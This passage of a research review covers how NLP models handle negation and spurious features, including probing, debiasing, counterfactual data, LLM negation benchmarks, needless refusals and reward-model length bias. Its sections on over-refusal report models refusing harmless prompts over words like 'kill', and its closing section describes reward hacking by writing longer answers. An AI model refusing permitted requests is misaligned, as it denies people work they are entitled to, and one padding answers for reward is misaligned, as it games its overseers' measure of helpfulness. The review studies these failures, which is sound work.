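| "bad" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "not bad" | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The first round of INLP deletes the negation column. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, a linear probe trained with the log-loss learns nothing about "not" from the other two columns, so the erasure ends there. The label column survives, and the model still gets every sentence right. (A neural network could still detect "not", because a sentence with "good" and a negative label must contain it. This may be similar to how the network recovered gender from the word vectors.)

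Now suppose the probe's training data has equal numbers of sentences with and without "not", but 70% of each group contain "good", as in the original corpus. Then 70% of the sentences with "not" are negative, compared with 30% of the others. The second probe can use the label column to detect "not" with 70% accuracy, so INLP deletes that column as well. Only the adjective is left, and the best remaining rule ignores "not" and gets all the negated sentences wrong.

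Joshi and colleagues trained their probes on equal numbers of examples with and without the feature. If entailments were still more common among the high-overlap examples, the probes may have deleted part of what encodes the label. It would help to train each round's probe on examples that all have the same label, a refinement that Ravfogel and colleagues describe. In the film example, one round on positive sentences and one on negative sentences would delete the adjective and negation columns but leave the label column intact.

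Repeated projection can also cause damage itself. 300 rounds remove nearly a third of RoBERTa's 1,024 dimensions. *Shielded Representations* notes that each projection shrinks the representation, which eventually approaches zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less. The punctuation result is some evidence that INLP isn't always destructive, but "!!" may be easier to remove cleanly than overlap.

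### Accuracy can fall even when the feature is irrelevant

It would be tempting to conclude that a feature is necessary whenever removing it lowers accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show why this doesn't follow. In their simplest example, the correct answer depends on two core features, and a spurious feature s is also calculated from them:

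y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

Here s adds no information, because anyone who knows z₁ and z₂ can work out both y and s. But suppose there is only one training example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so that s = 1 and y = 2. Like Puli and colleagues, they assume that training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

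z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The training example contained no information about z₂, but using s introduced a guess about z₂'s weight. The correct weight is 2, so this guess is better than 0 if α is between 0 and 4 and worse outside that range. Khani and Liang also proved that removing s can either raise or lower the error even if s and y are independent in both the training and the test data.

They found similar effects in real data. In one experiment, a network with 1,000 labelled training photographs predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the celebrity wore earrings.

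| Celebrity is wearing | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photographs | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, even though earrings aren't needed to recognise lipstick. Accuracy rose in the two groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and fell in the two where it gives the right one. In another experiment, with handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training data grew.

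Accuracy on these groups is more informative than average accuracy. Removing an irrelevant shortcut should help on the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, as it did for celebrities wearing only earrings. But when Joshi and colleagues erased overlap, accuracy fell most on the examples that the overlap shortcut gets wrong. We would expect this if the model needed overlap to get them right, although damage from INLP itself may have contributed.

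Correcting a model's answers directly can also make correct answers wrong. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that read clinical notes. For 16 diseases where gender should make no difference, changing one gendered word altered the Llama 3.1 8B model's diagnosis in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases. Their method tracks which answer the model favours from layer to layer and adjusts the output only when that pattern suggests a correction is likely to help. It fixed 17.7% of the errors and spoiled 1.3% of the correct answers. When they corrected every document instead, the share of correct positive diagnoses spoiled rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

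### Measuring what remains

Balancing and similar methods change a model's answers, but they may leave the feature in its representation. A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of whether the feature remains, because a probe can learn almost anything with enough data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort the probe needs to extract the feature.

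Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the model's representations, but only the sender knows which inputs have the feature. The sender transmits this information in portions. The first portion, 0.1% of the data, costs one bit per example, as it would for random guesses. Both sides then train the same probe on the portions sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next portion. If the probe gives the correct answer a probability of p, sending that answer costs −log₂ p bits. A feature that is easy to read out soon becomes cheap to transmit. Compression is the cost of sending everything at the initial rate divided by the actual cost:

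compression = cost without a probe / cost with the probe

A compression of 4, for instance, means that each yes-or-no answer costs a quarter of a bit on average.

Voita and Titov tested this by training probes to predict parts of speech and, as a control, tags they assigned to words at random. In the lowest layer of one language model, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Compression was correctly higher for the real tags (29.5) than for the random ones (16.9).

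Joshi and colleagues first measured compression in two versions of their artificial task. In one, the symbol 2 reverses the label, and in the other it is irrelevant because only the first two symbols matter. They varied how strongly the symbol predicted the label and measured how easily a probe could detect it in the trained network. When the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as the correlation weakened. When it reversed the label, it stayed easy to detect even with no correlation, as expected, since a network can't reverse the label at the right times without tracking the symbol.

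### Does debiasing hide the feature?

A surprising earlier result in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) prompted this experiment. The paper compared ordinary BERT models with models trained to avoid shortcuts. The training methods it tested use a second, weaker model that relies mostly on the shortcut, and reduce how much the main model learns from examples that are easy for the weaker one.

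On MultiNLI, the ordinarily trained model had a compression of 3.2 for overlap. The debiased models all had higher compression, from 3.6 to 4.9, and their accuracy on the relevant non-entailments in HANS rose from 39% to between 53% and 75%. So they relied less on overlap as a shortcut while encoding it more clearly. Greater robustness correlated with higher compression in six of the seven combinations of dataset and feature, all except negation on MultiNLI. However, each correlation came from only six to eight models, and on SNLI two debiased models improved on HANS while encoding overlap less clearly than the ordinary one.

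Joshi and colleagues argue that this happens because overlap is necessary. If so, debiasing should make an irrelevant feature harder to read out. They repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-large and got these compression values:

| Training method | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
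| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

(Subsampling discards examples until the data is balanced. Product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by the weaker model's during training, so that the main model has to learn what the other one misses.)

As predicted, the values for the two necessary features never fell. But subsampling barely changed them, so balancing the data doesn't seem to make these features much easier to read out. The results for "!!" are not consistent enough to support the argument. Its compression fell sharply with subsampling and group DRO but only slightly with product of experts, and it rose slightly with debiased focal loss.

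Even after subsampling, "!!" was much easier to detect than overlap. It took 0.10 bits per example, up from 0.02 before subsampling, while overlap took 0.28. Two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence are easy to notice whether or not they matter, so a high compression value doesn't show that a feature is necessary. The change in compression after subsampling is more informative.

The formula for debiased focal loss suggests why it may not hide the feature:

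loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weaker model and the main model give to the correct label, and γ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. In the confounded film corpus, 190 of the 200 sentences with "not" are negative. A weaker model that sees only "not" would give each of them a 95% chance of being negative. The total weight of each group in training is then:

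| γ | 190 "not good" sentences | 10 "not bad" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 190 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 9.025 |

At γ = 1 the two groups are balanced. At γ = 2, "not bad" has 95% of the weight, so "not" predicts a positive label as strongly as it used to predict a negative one. The same could happen with "!!", in which case tracking it would still help the model predict the label. This is only a possible explanation, but it fits another finding by Mendelson and Belinkov, that overlap became steadily easier to read out as they raised γ from 1 to 4.

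A feature that is easier for a probe to read isn't necessarily a bad sign. A developer who treats successful probing for a word like "not" as a failure of debiasing could remove information that the model needs.

### Edits that flip the label

Developers can leave a feature visible and add examples that show what changes the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. For one premise that described a man with glasses, a worker changed the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses".

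An older kind of neural network trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 79.3% of the original test reviews right but only 55.7% of the edited ones. After training on both kinds of review, it got 81.7% of the original and 92.0% of the edited ones right. On SNLI, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis did hardly better than guessing when it was trained on the combined data, so the edits had removed most of the giveaway words' predictive value.

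But the combined data is also larger. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compares edited examples with a similar number of ordinary new ones and finds that the edited examples give no advantage on data from other sources. They sometimes made models less robust on challenge sets.

One explanation, from Joshi and He (2021) in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that edits teach a model about the features the editors changed and can make it neglect the others. If every editor turns "eating" into "drinking" to create a contradiction, the verb explains all the label changes, and the model is less likely to detect a later contradiction in which "two children" becomes "three children". Joshi and He proved that, in a simplified linear model, editing only some of the useful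 features can be worse than not editing at all. With all the features on a common scale, this happens when the edited ones carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

Their experiments with RoBERTa showed the same problem. A model trained on edits that insert words got 79% of such edits right, compared with 75% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples. On edits that change a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55%, while the one trained on ordinary examples scored 69%.

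The edits also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, because workers again used negation to create contradictions. On MultiNLI examples that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, models trained on the edited data got 55.7% right, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

The editors of the film corpus would need to make more than one kind of edit. If they only turn every "good" into "not good", then "good" appears equally often with both labels, but "not" is always negative, so the crude rule that "not" means negative fits the data perfectly. If they also turn "bad" into "not bad", the rule no longer fits. Joshi and He found that models did better on MultiNLI when the same number of training examples covered more kinds of edit.

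### Keeping the word and changing its context

Several recent methods keep the suspect word and change the text around it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* leaves the hypothesis unchanged and has GPT-5 mini rewrite the premise. For example, moving two boys' trampoline indoors in the premise changes the label of "The boys are outside" from entailment to contradiction. In SNLI, "nobody is" always indicated a contradiction, but in the new pairs it appears equally often with a different label.

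Each pass through the data mixes these pairs with a new random sample of ordinary examples, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned before. After this training, ELECTRA, a small model, got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell about a point, to 88.4%. The same process produced the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from learning patterns in GPT-5 mini's output. Many of the targeted phrases, such as "is sleeping" and "a cat", have nothing to do with negation, so the result doesn't show how much better the model handles "nobody".

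*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows larger changes. It uses a language model to break a text into short statements, rewrites the ones that determine the label, keeps the ones that contain suspect words, and then turns the statements back into a text. The method beat other ways of adding training examples in most comparisons on two NLI datasets and two sets of film reviews.

However, the system decides which words are suspect by asking several classifiers which words matter to them. It treats a word as important to the label if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as suspect if only a minority do. This could work well for a director's name that misleads one model. But if all the classifiers had learned that "not" means "negative", the system would count the word as important and might rewrite it instead of keeping it in a new context. (Developers can add suspect words by hand,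 which would avoid this.)

Other researchers teach negation before a model learns any particular task. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) starts with 50,000 sentences such as "I will go to school" and pairs each with a hedged version ("I will probably go to school") and a negated one ("I will not go to school"). Training moves the representation of the original sentence closer to that of the hedged version and further from that of the negated one. This should help a model distinguish a sentence from its negation, but a classifier still has to learn how the change in meaning affects its labels.

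In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use PN and PS to decide which words a sentiment classifier should rely on. They point out that when several words in a sentence express the same sentiment, each one seems to have little effect, as with Pearl's two riflemen. Their estimates assume monotonicity, which is reasonable for "brilliant" or "boring" but false for "not".

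## Do current language models use necessary features properly?

At the end of their 2022 paper, Joshi and colleagues worried that developers might be able to do little about how models use necessary features, because models fail on rare combinations of a word like "not" with other words. But they thought large language models were promising. Pretraining already exposes these models to many constructions, and they can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without a large and skewed training set. Developers can also use the prompt to specify how to approach the task, for instance by reasoning step by step.

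Four years later, the results are mixed. Two recent models make no mistakes on a test that defines "not" exactly, but one of them often answers ordinary questions containing "not" as if the word were missing.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, so "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked whether each new question was grammatical, clear and a negation of the whole original. About 17% failed, which left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

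They asked a model the two questions in each pair separately and counted only the pairs where it answered the original correctly. In those pairs, giving the same answer to the negated question is always a mistake.

| Model | Repeated the original answer | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
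| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

(Llama and OLMo can't read images, so their figures come from four benchmarks.)

When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. When they kept the same answer, they behaved like the film-corpus rule that ignores "not".

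On average, the six open models repeated an answer more often the more confident they had been in it, although the strength of this pattern varied by model. Confidence should have had the opposite effect, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it especially easy to rule Madrid out.

The models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare, models were more likely to repeat the original answer if it was one they tended to give to negated questions anyway. For example, a model that answers "Paris" whenever someone asks what is not a country's capital would be right about every country except France. This resembles the crude rule that "not" always means "negative".

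Hardly anyone would ask some of these questions, such as "What is never the capital of India?" or "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?", and almost any answer to them would be correct. A model that replies "New Delhi" may be treating the negation as the writer's slip. That reading is more plausible when the original question has an obvious answer, which could explain part of the link with confidence. The eight models are also mid-sized or everyday production models, not the strongest available, so the figures don't show how often the best models make this mistake.

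### From Madrid to Paris

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to see how "not" changes an answer. A transformer processes each word at its own position in the text, and components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. The researchers replaced some of this information with the corresponding information from the question without "not" and measured how far the model's preference moved back toward the original answer.

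Very little information went directly from "not" to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Replacing that path moved the preference by only 1.3% of the full distance. The main route was through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Replacing the path from "not" to those words moved the preference by 15.1%, and replacing the path from those words to the end moved it by 21.9%.

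The word "not" shifted the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was. The average cosine similarity to the mean shift was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. In the layers after it, some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then make particular cities, such as Paris, more likely answers.

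To test whether these parts cause the change, the researchers took 1,540 cases where Gemma 3 12B had given a suitable alternative and returned the parts to the values they had without "not" ("Reset" in the table).

| Intervention | Original answer came back |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Remove the negation signal | 41.8% |
| Reset five attention heads | 37.4% |
| Reset 256 neurons | 43.6% |
| Reset the heads and the neurons | 56.3% |

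Resetting the heads and neurons together moved the model's preference 35% of the way back, compared with 2% for the same number of randomly chosen ones.

The evidence for a shared signal is weaker in other model families. Removing this signal raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen, and it made no difference in Llama at the layer used for this comparison. It is also unclear whether the neurons mainly promote an alternative. Doubling their response to "not" lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.3, but it also lowered that of the alternative by 1.1.

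In the failures, the same parts responded to "not", but more weakly. One head's attention to words like "Spain" dropped from 36% to 9% when Gemma 3 12B changed its answer, but from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. When the responses of selected heads and neurons were strengthened in 606 failures, the model still repeated its answer in 58% of them. Similar interventions in the other three models left between 54% and 67% of the repetitions.

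Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction is too weak to overturn a strongly supported answer. But their check doesn't fully support this. In all four models, the attention paths they selected gave the original answer no more support in the failures than in the successes. So it remains unclear why confident answers are harder to overturn.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) attributes errors on negated prompts more to a competing process. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the middle layers compute a representation of the negated idea, but some attention heads in late layers promote words that usually go with the idea itself. Disabling attention in the late layers greatly improved accuracy on negated prompts. The researchers traced these shortcut heads to pretraining, where models learn short word patterns before longer ones. The two accounts are compatible, since a weak correction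 is easier to override, and in both the model registers "not" but gives it too little weight.

### A bigger correction for a surer answer

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A language model gives every possible next token a score, and ALiT exaggerates the change that "not" already makes to those scores:

target = s(original) + β ( s(negated) − s(original) )

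Here s(original) and s(negated) are the untrained model's scores for the two questions. With β = 1, the target is the model's response to the negated question. The method uses the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, at which some other answer beats the original answer by as much as the original answer had led the runner-up.

Suppose a model scores "Madrid" at 10 and "Paris" at 6 without "not", and at 8 and 7 with it. Both scores move in the right direction, but Madrid's is still higher. Madrid originally led by 4, so Paris now has to lead by 4. Multiplying both changes by a β of about 2.7 achieves this, giving Madrid 4.7 and Paris 8.7. If Madrid had started at 12 and "not" had changed the scores by the same amounts, β would have to be 4, so a more confident original answer gets a larger correction.

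The training used 14,951 pairs of factual questions from one benchmark, PopQA, and penalized Gemma 3 12B for changing its answers to ordinary questions. The table shows the results on the other five benchmarks. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer to each type of question.

| Training method | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
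| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Imitate example answers | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Make the original answer less likely | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Prefer an example answer to the original | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The last two methods taught the model to avoid "Madrid" but often not to name a city instead. Apart from diversity, imitating example answers looks nearly as good as ALiT. Its diversity on PopQA fell to 8%, so a single answer made up about 92% of the responses to each type of question. The model had learned something close to the rule "when you see 'not', say Paris", so it got worse where that rule fails, which is when the untrained model's favourite answer is also the original answer. In those cases, the model changed its answer 34.2% of the time before this training and 18.8% after it.

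Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised that figure to 40.2%, and to 67.1% where the favourite was a different answer. Both numbers are well below ALiT's overall 85.0%, so they must have been calculated differently or contain an error. ALiT barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary questions and lowered its average on four general benchmarks only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Yoon and colleagues tested ALiT on only one model.

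### Following a stated meaning of "not"

"Not" can also mean different things in different settings. A court that finds no proof of guilt treats the defendant as not guilty, but a doctor who finds no sign of a disease may not be able to rule it out. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can apply the meaning a prompt specifies.

Their problems are sets of rules that refer to each other. Here is a simple invented one: the lamp is on if the heater is not on, and the heater is on if the lamp is not on. The rules allow either device to be on, but not both. Whether the lamp is on then depends on the reading of "not":

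| Reading | Answer |
|---|---|
| Credulous: accept what holds in at least one consistent arrangement | yes |
| Skeptical: accept only what holds in every consistent arrangement | no |
| Well-founded: leave a statement undefined if the rules go round in a circle | undefined |
| Procedural: try to prove the statement, and treat failure as "not" | the search never ends |

Bao and colleagues generated 120 rule sets and used logic software to work out the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every one right under all four readings. OpenAI's o4-mini scored at least 98% on three of them but 81% on the well-founded one, where it tended to turn "undefined" into "false". Three older open models did much worse:

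| Model | Range over the four readings | Answer changed when the rules were reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 59–74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 31–72% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31–67% | 64% |

Reordering the rules never changes the correct answer, and it changed the answers of the two best models in at most 1% of cases.

Llama and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on rule sets where all four readings agree, but only 30% to 52% where the readings differ, even though the rule sets were the same size. They could follow the rules but often didn't adjust to the meaning of "not" that the prompt gave them. (DeepSeek-R1's score partly reflects how it reported its answers. Its written reasoning often reached "undefined" without choosing the matching option.)

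Prompting the open models to work step by step, stating the value of each proposition before answering, raised their accuracy on a second set of problems from 59% to 82% for Qwen, from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 62% for Llama. Having them translate the rules into a program for a logic solver raised it further, to 95%, 89% and 74% respectively. Training was less reliable. It raised a small Gemma model's accuracy from 41% to 91% on problems worded like its training examples, but didn't improve it on the same problems in more abstract wording.

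Claude Sonnet 5 thus made no mistakes on Bao and colleagues' problems, but it repeated the original answer in about 40% of cases in Yoon and colleagues' test. Bao and colleagues define "not" exactly, and their problems make little sense unless one works through the negation. By contrast, "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question that is likely to get a quick reply. The model evidently can reason about negation but doesn't always do so. Bao and colleagues point out that their rule sets are artificial and that they tested the best models at only one level of complexity, so a perfect score doesn't show that these models can handle a real legal code.

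### Should he rob the store?

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. In each run, the model read either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", chose "agree" or "disagree", and then explained its choice. A model that agrees with the first sentence in 40% of runs should agree with the second in about 60%.

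The US commercial models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob the store, but disagreed 98% of the time that he should not. Across all the dilemmas, four small open models agreed with the proposed action 24% of the time and disagreed with its negation 77% of the time. Taken at face value, these results mean that telling a model someone should not do something made it far more likely to approve of the action.

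Elkins and Chun then had people read 198 of the responses. Of the 102 that had been counted as approving of the action, 39 did not approve of it. In 25 of those, the explanation argued against the action. A model would disagree with a sentence like "He should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. It seems to have disagreed with robbing and overlooked "not", like the film rule that uses only the adjective. After correcting for such cases, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models approved of the action 34% of the time with "should" and 26% with "should not", which is quite different from the uncorrected result.

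So the models don't generally start to favour robbery when they read "should not", but many fail to connect "agree" and "disagree" to the negated sentence. That would matter to anyone who reads only the verdict. The models had to give their verdict before explaining it, so they couldn't reason first.

Explicit reasoning again seems to help. Elkins and Chun score each model by how much its apparent approval varies across four wordings. Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without. Two of the four wordings also add a goal and a condition, so the score doesn't measure negation alone.

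Models can also treat two ways of writing the same negation very differently. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about words like "probably" and "might". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, is it true that they might be there? Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance. Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between negating a question with a word like "incorrect" and negating it with "not correct". Some of that gap may be reasonable, because "Is it not correct that ...?" can suggest that the expected answer is yes, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge.

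Their models were given no examples in their prompts. Joshi and colleagues hoped that including examples, among other things, would help, but this can reintroduce the problem of skewed data on a small scale. Hasan and colleagues cite research in which earlier models favoured whichever label was most common, or came last, among the examples.

### Killing a computer program

When models misread negation in these tests, they usually give the negating word too little weight, whereas they often give too much weight to words that suggest danger.

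Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the word "kill" affects whether a request is harmful. "How do I kill my neighbour?" becomes harmless if you replace "kill" with "thank", so the word is necessary there. But it isn't sufficient, because "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless. "Kill" makes a request harmful only in combination with something else. Even a human target isn't enough, since someone may ask how to stop a person from killing their neighbour.

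Röttger and colleagues drew attention to needless refusals in 2023 with XSTest, which *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes as 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Some models of that period refused often. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 2 13B refused 74% of requests to judge whether texts were offensive when the prompt didn't require an answer. The same models rarely refused NLI questions. A request to judge a text isn't offensive just because the text contains an offensive word.

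Current models have nearly solved XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of its harmless prompts. The models refused 59.7% to 98.4% of the prompts in sets of harmful requests, so they weren't simply answering everything. But they refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to be harder. XSTest has been public for years, so developers have had time to correct the mistakes it exposes.

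Some companies run a separate classifier that can block a prompt before the model sees it, so not every refusal comes from the model. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts, and the model refused another 790. Sets labelled harmless accounted for 517 of the blocked prompts. On one set of difficult harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to read "kill" in context would not reduce the share blocked by the classifier.

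Refusal rates also vary widely between companies and subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts from biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on the harmless prompts, although there were only 12 of these. With the same framing, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused at most 0.6% of all the prompts, harmless or not. This gap may well reflect different policies on biology more than different reactions to particular words. One alternative framing raised Nova Pro's rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

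### Training data or missing context?

A model might refuse a harmless request because it learned in training to associate a word with refusing, or because the request is ambiguous. The first problem calls for better training data, and the second for more information from the user.

The clearest evidence about training comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), in which researchers trained models on answers to 256 harmful requests. In five versions of this data, they added a standard refusal statement only to the roughly 51 answers that contained a chosen keyword, then tested the model on 50 harmless requests related to that keyword. Both repeating a fixed phrase and linking it to particular words affected needless refusals. Models trained on answers that gave only the reasons for declining, without the standard phrase, refused fewer harmless requests. Even a neutral opening phrase that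 didn't mention safety led to more needless refusals than the reasons alone.

A model can also associate ordinary phrasing with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training requests and removed the explicitly harmful words, leaving the ordinary phrasing around them. In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that were refused were closer to this leftover phrasing than those that were answered. This looks like confounding. If people who write harmful examples tend to phrase them alike, a model can learn to react to the phrasing. But closeness alone doesn't prove that the leftover phrasing caused the refusals.

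Skewed data doesn't always produce a shortcut. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant clues in the data for the last stage of training. In one dataset, for example, correct answers tended to contain a date. They trained 162 versions of Llama 3 models on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples followed the planted pattern. Accuracy often fell when more examples followed the pattern, but sometimes it barely changed or even rose. Models trained to imitate correct answers were more robust on questions about documents, while models trained on pairs of better and worse answers did better on mathematics.

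When context is missing, many questions have both a safe and an unsafe interpretation, and *FalseReject* (2025) names this ambiguity as an important reason for needless refusals. It recommends answering the safe interpretation, explaining what would be a concern, and inviting the user to clarify. Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), who had turned to chatbots for mental health support, similarly wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. Some felt insulted or watched when a chatbot refused and treated them as a risk.

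Replacing a word with a synonym can help separate the two causes, because it doesn't add any missing context. If ambiguity were the whole problem, the swap should make no difference. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models on harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse. They replaced the word that seemed to contribute most to the refusal with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. So part of the problem is the word itself, although a synonym may also remove some ambiguity, even if a judge considers its meaning the same. The remaining refusals could come from ambiguity, other words or the subject.

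They also added single words to the end of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5 4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher with ten words the researchers had ranked as most likely to cause refusals, including sexual and violent terms, than with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. This is partly reasonable, since a reader would also wonder why the word was there.

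A word's effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of other words when Zhang and colleagues added it to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but above only 70% when they added it to prompts the model almost always answered. Still, the model often gives a word more weight than its meaning in the sentence deserves.

### When a longer answer is better

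The same problem arises with answer length in training. Developers often train a chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, and the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. An answer's length affects its quality but doesn't determine it. A longer answer may well be better if someone asks for a detailed explanation, but it is worse if they ask for one sentence.

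*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the people who compare answers may unconsciously associate length with quality, which would make length look more important than it is. This is a form of confounding, like the SNLI workers' use of "nobody" for contradictions. A chatbot can then raise its score by writing more without being more helpful or accurate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as part of the most common form of reward hacking.

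A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with length. The invented scores below show when this can work. Before the penalty, the reward model prefers the long answer for both prompts.

| Prompt asks for | Short answer | Long answer | Long answer, minus 2 | Long answer, minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| A full explanation | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

With a penalty of 2, the short answer scores higher when the user wants one sentence, and the long answer scores higher when the user wants a full explanation. With a penalty of 5, the short answer scores higher both times. The penalty of 2 succeeds only because the reward model already added more points for length on the second prompt (4) than on the first (1). If it had added the same amount on both prompts, no penalty based on length alone could have ranked both pairs correctly, just as no additive classifier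 can handle "not good" and "not bad".

Recent methods estimate the effect of length more carefully. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line. This should avoid penalising some lengths too much and others too little, but a curve that depends only on length has the same limit as a fixed penalty. For reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, *CoLD* (2025) combines a length penalty with a second model that estimates how much wordy phrasing adds to the score, and aims to leave only the reward that comes from the content. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, training the reward model with a penalty on its dependence on length worked better than subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward model's scores.

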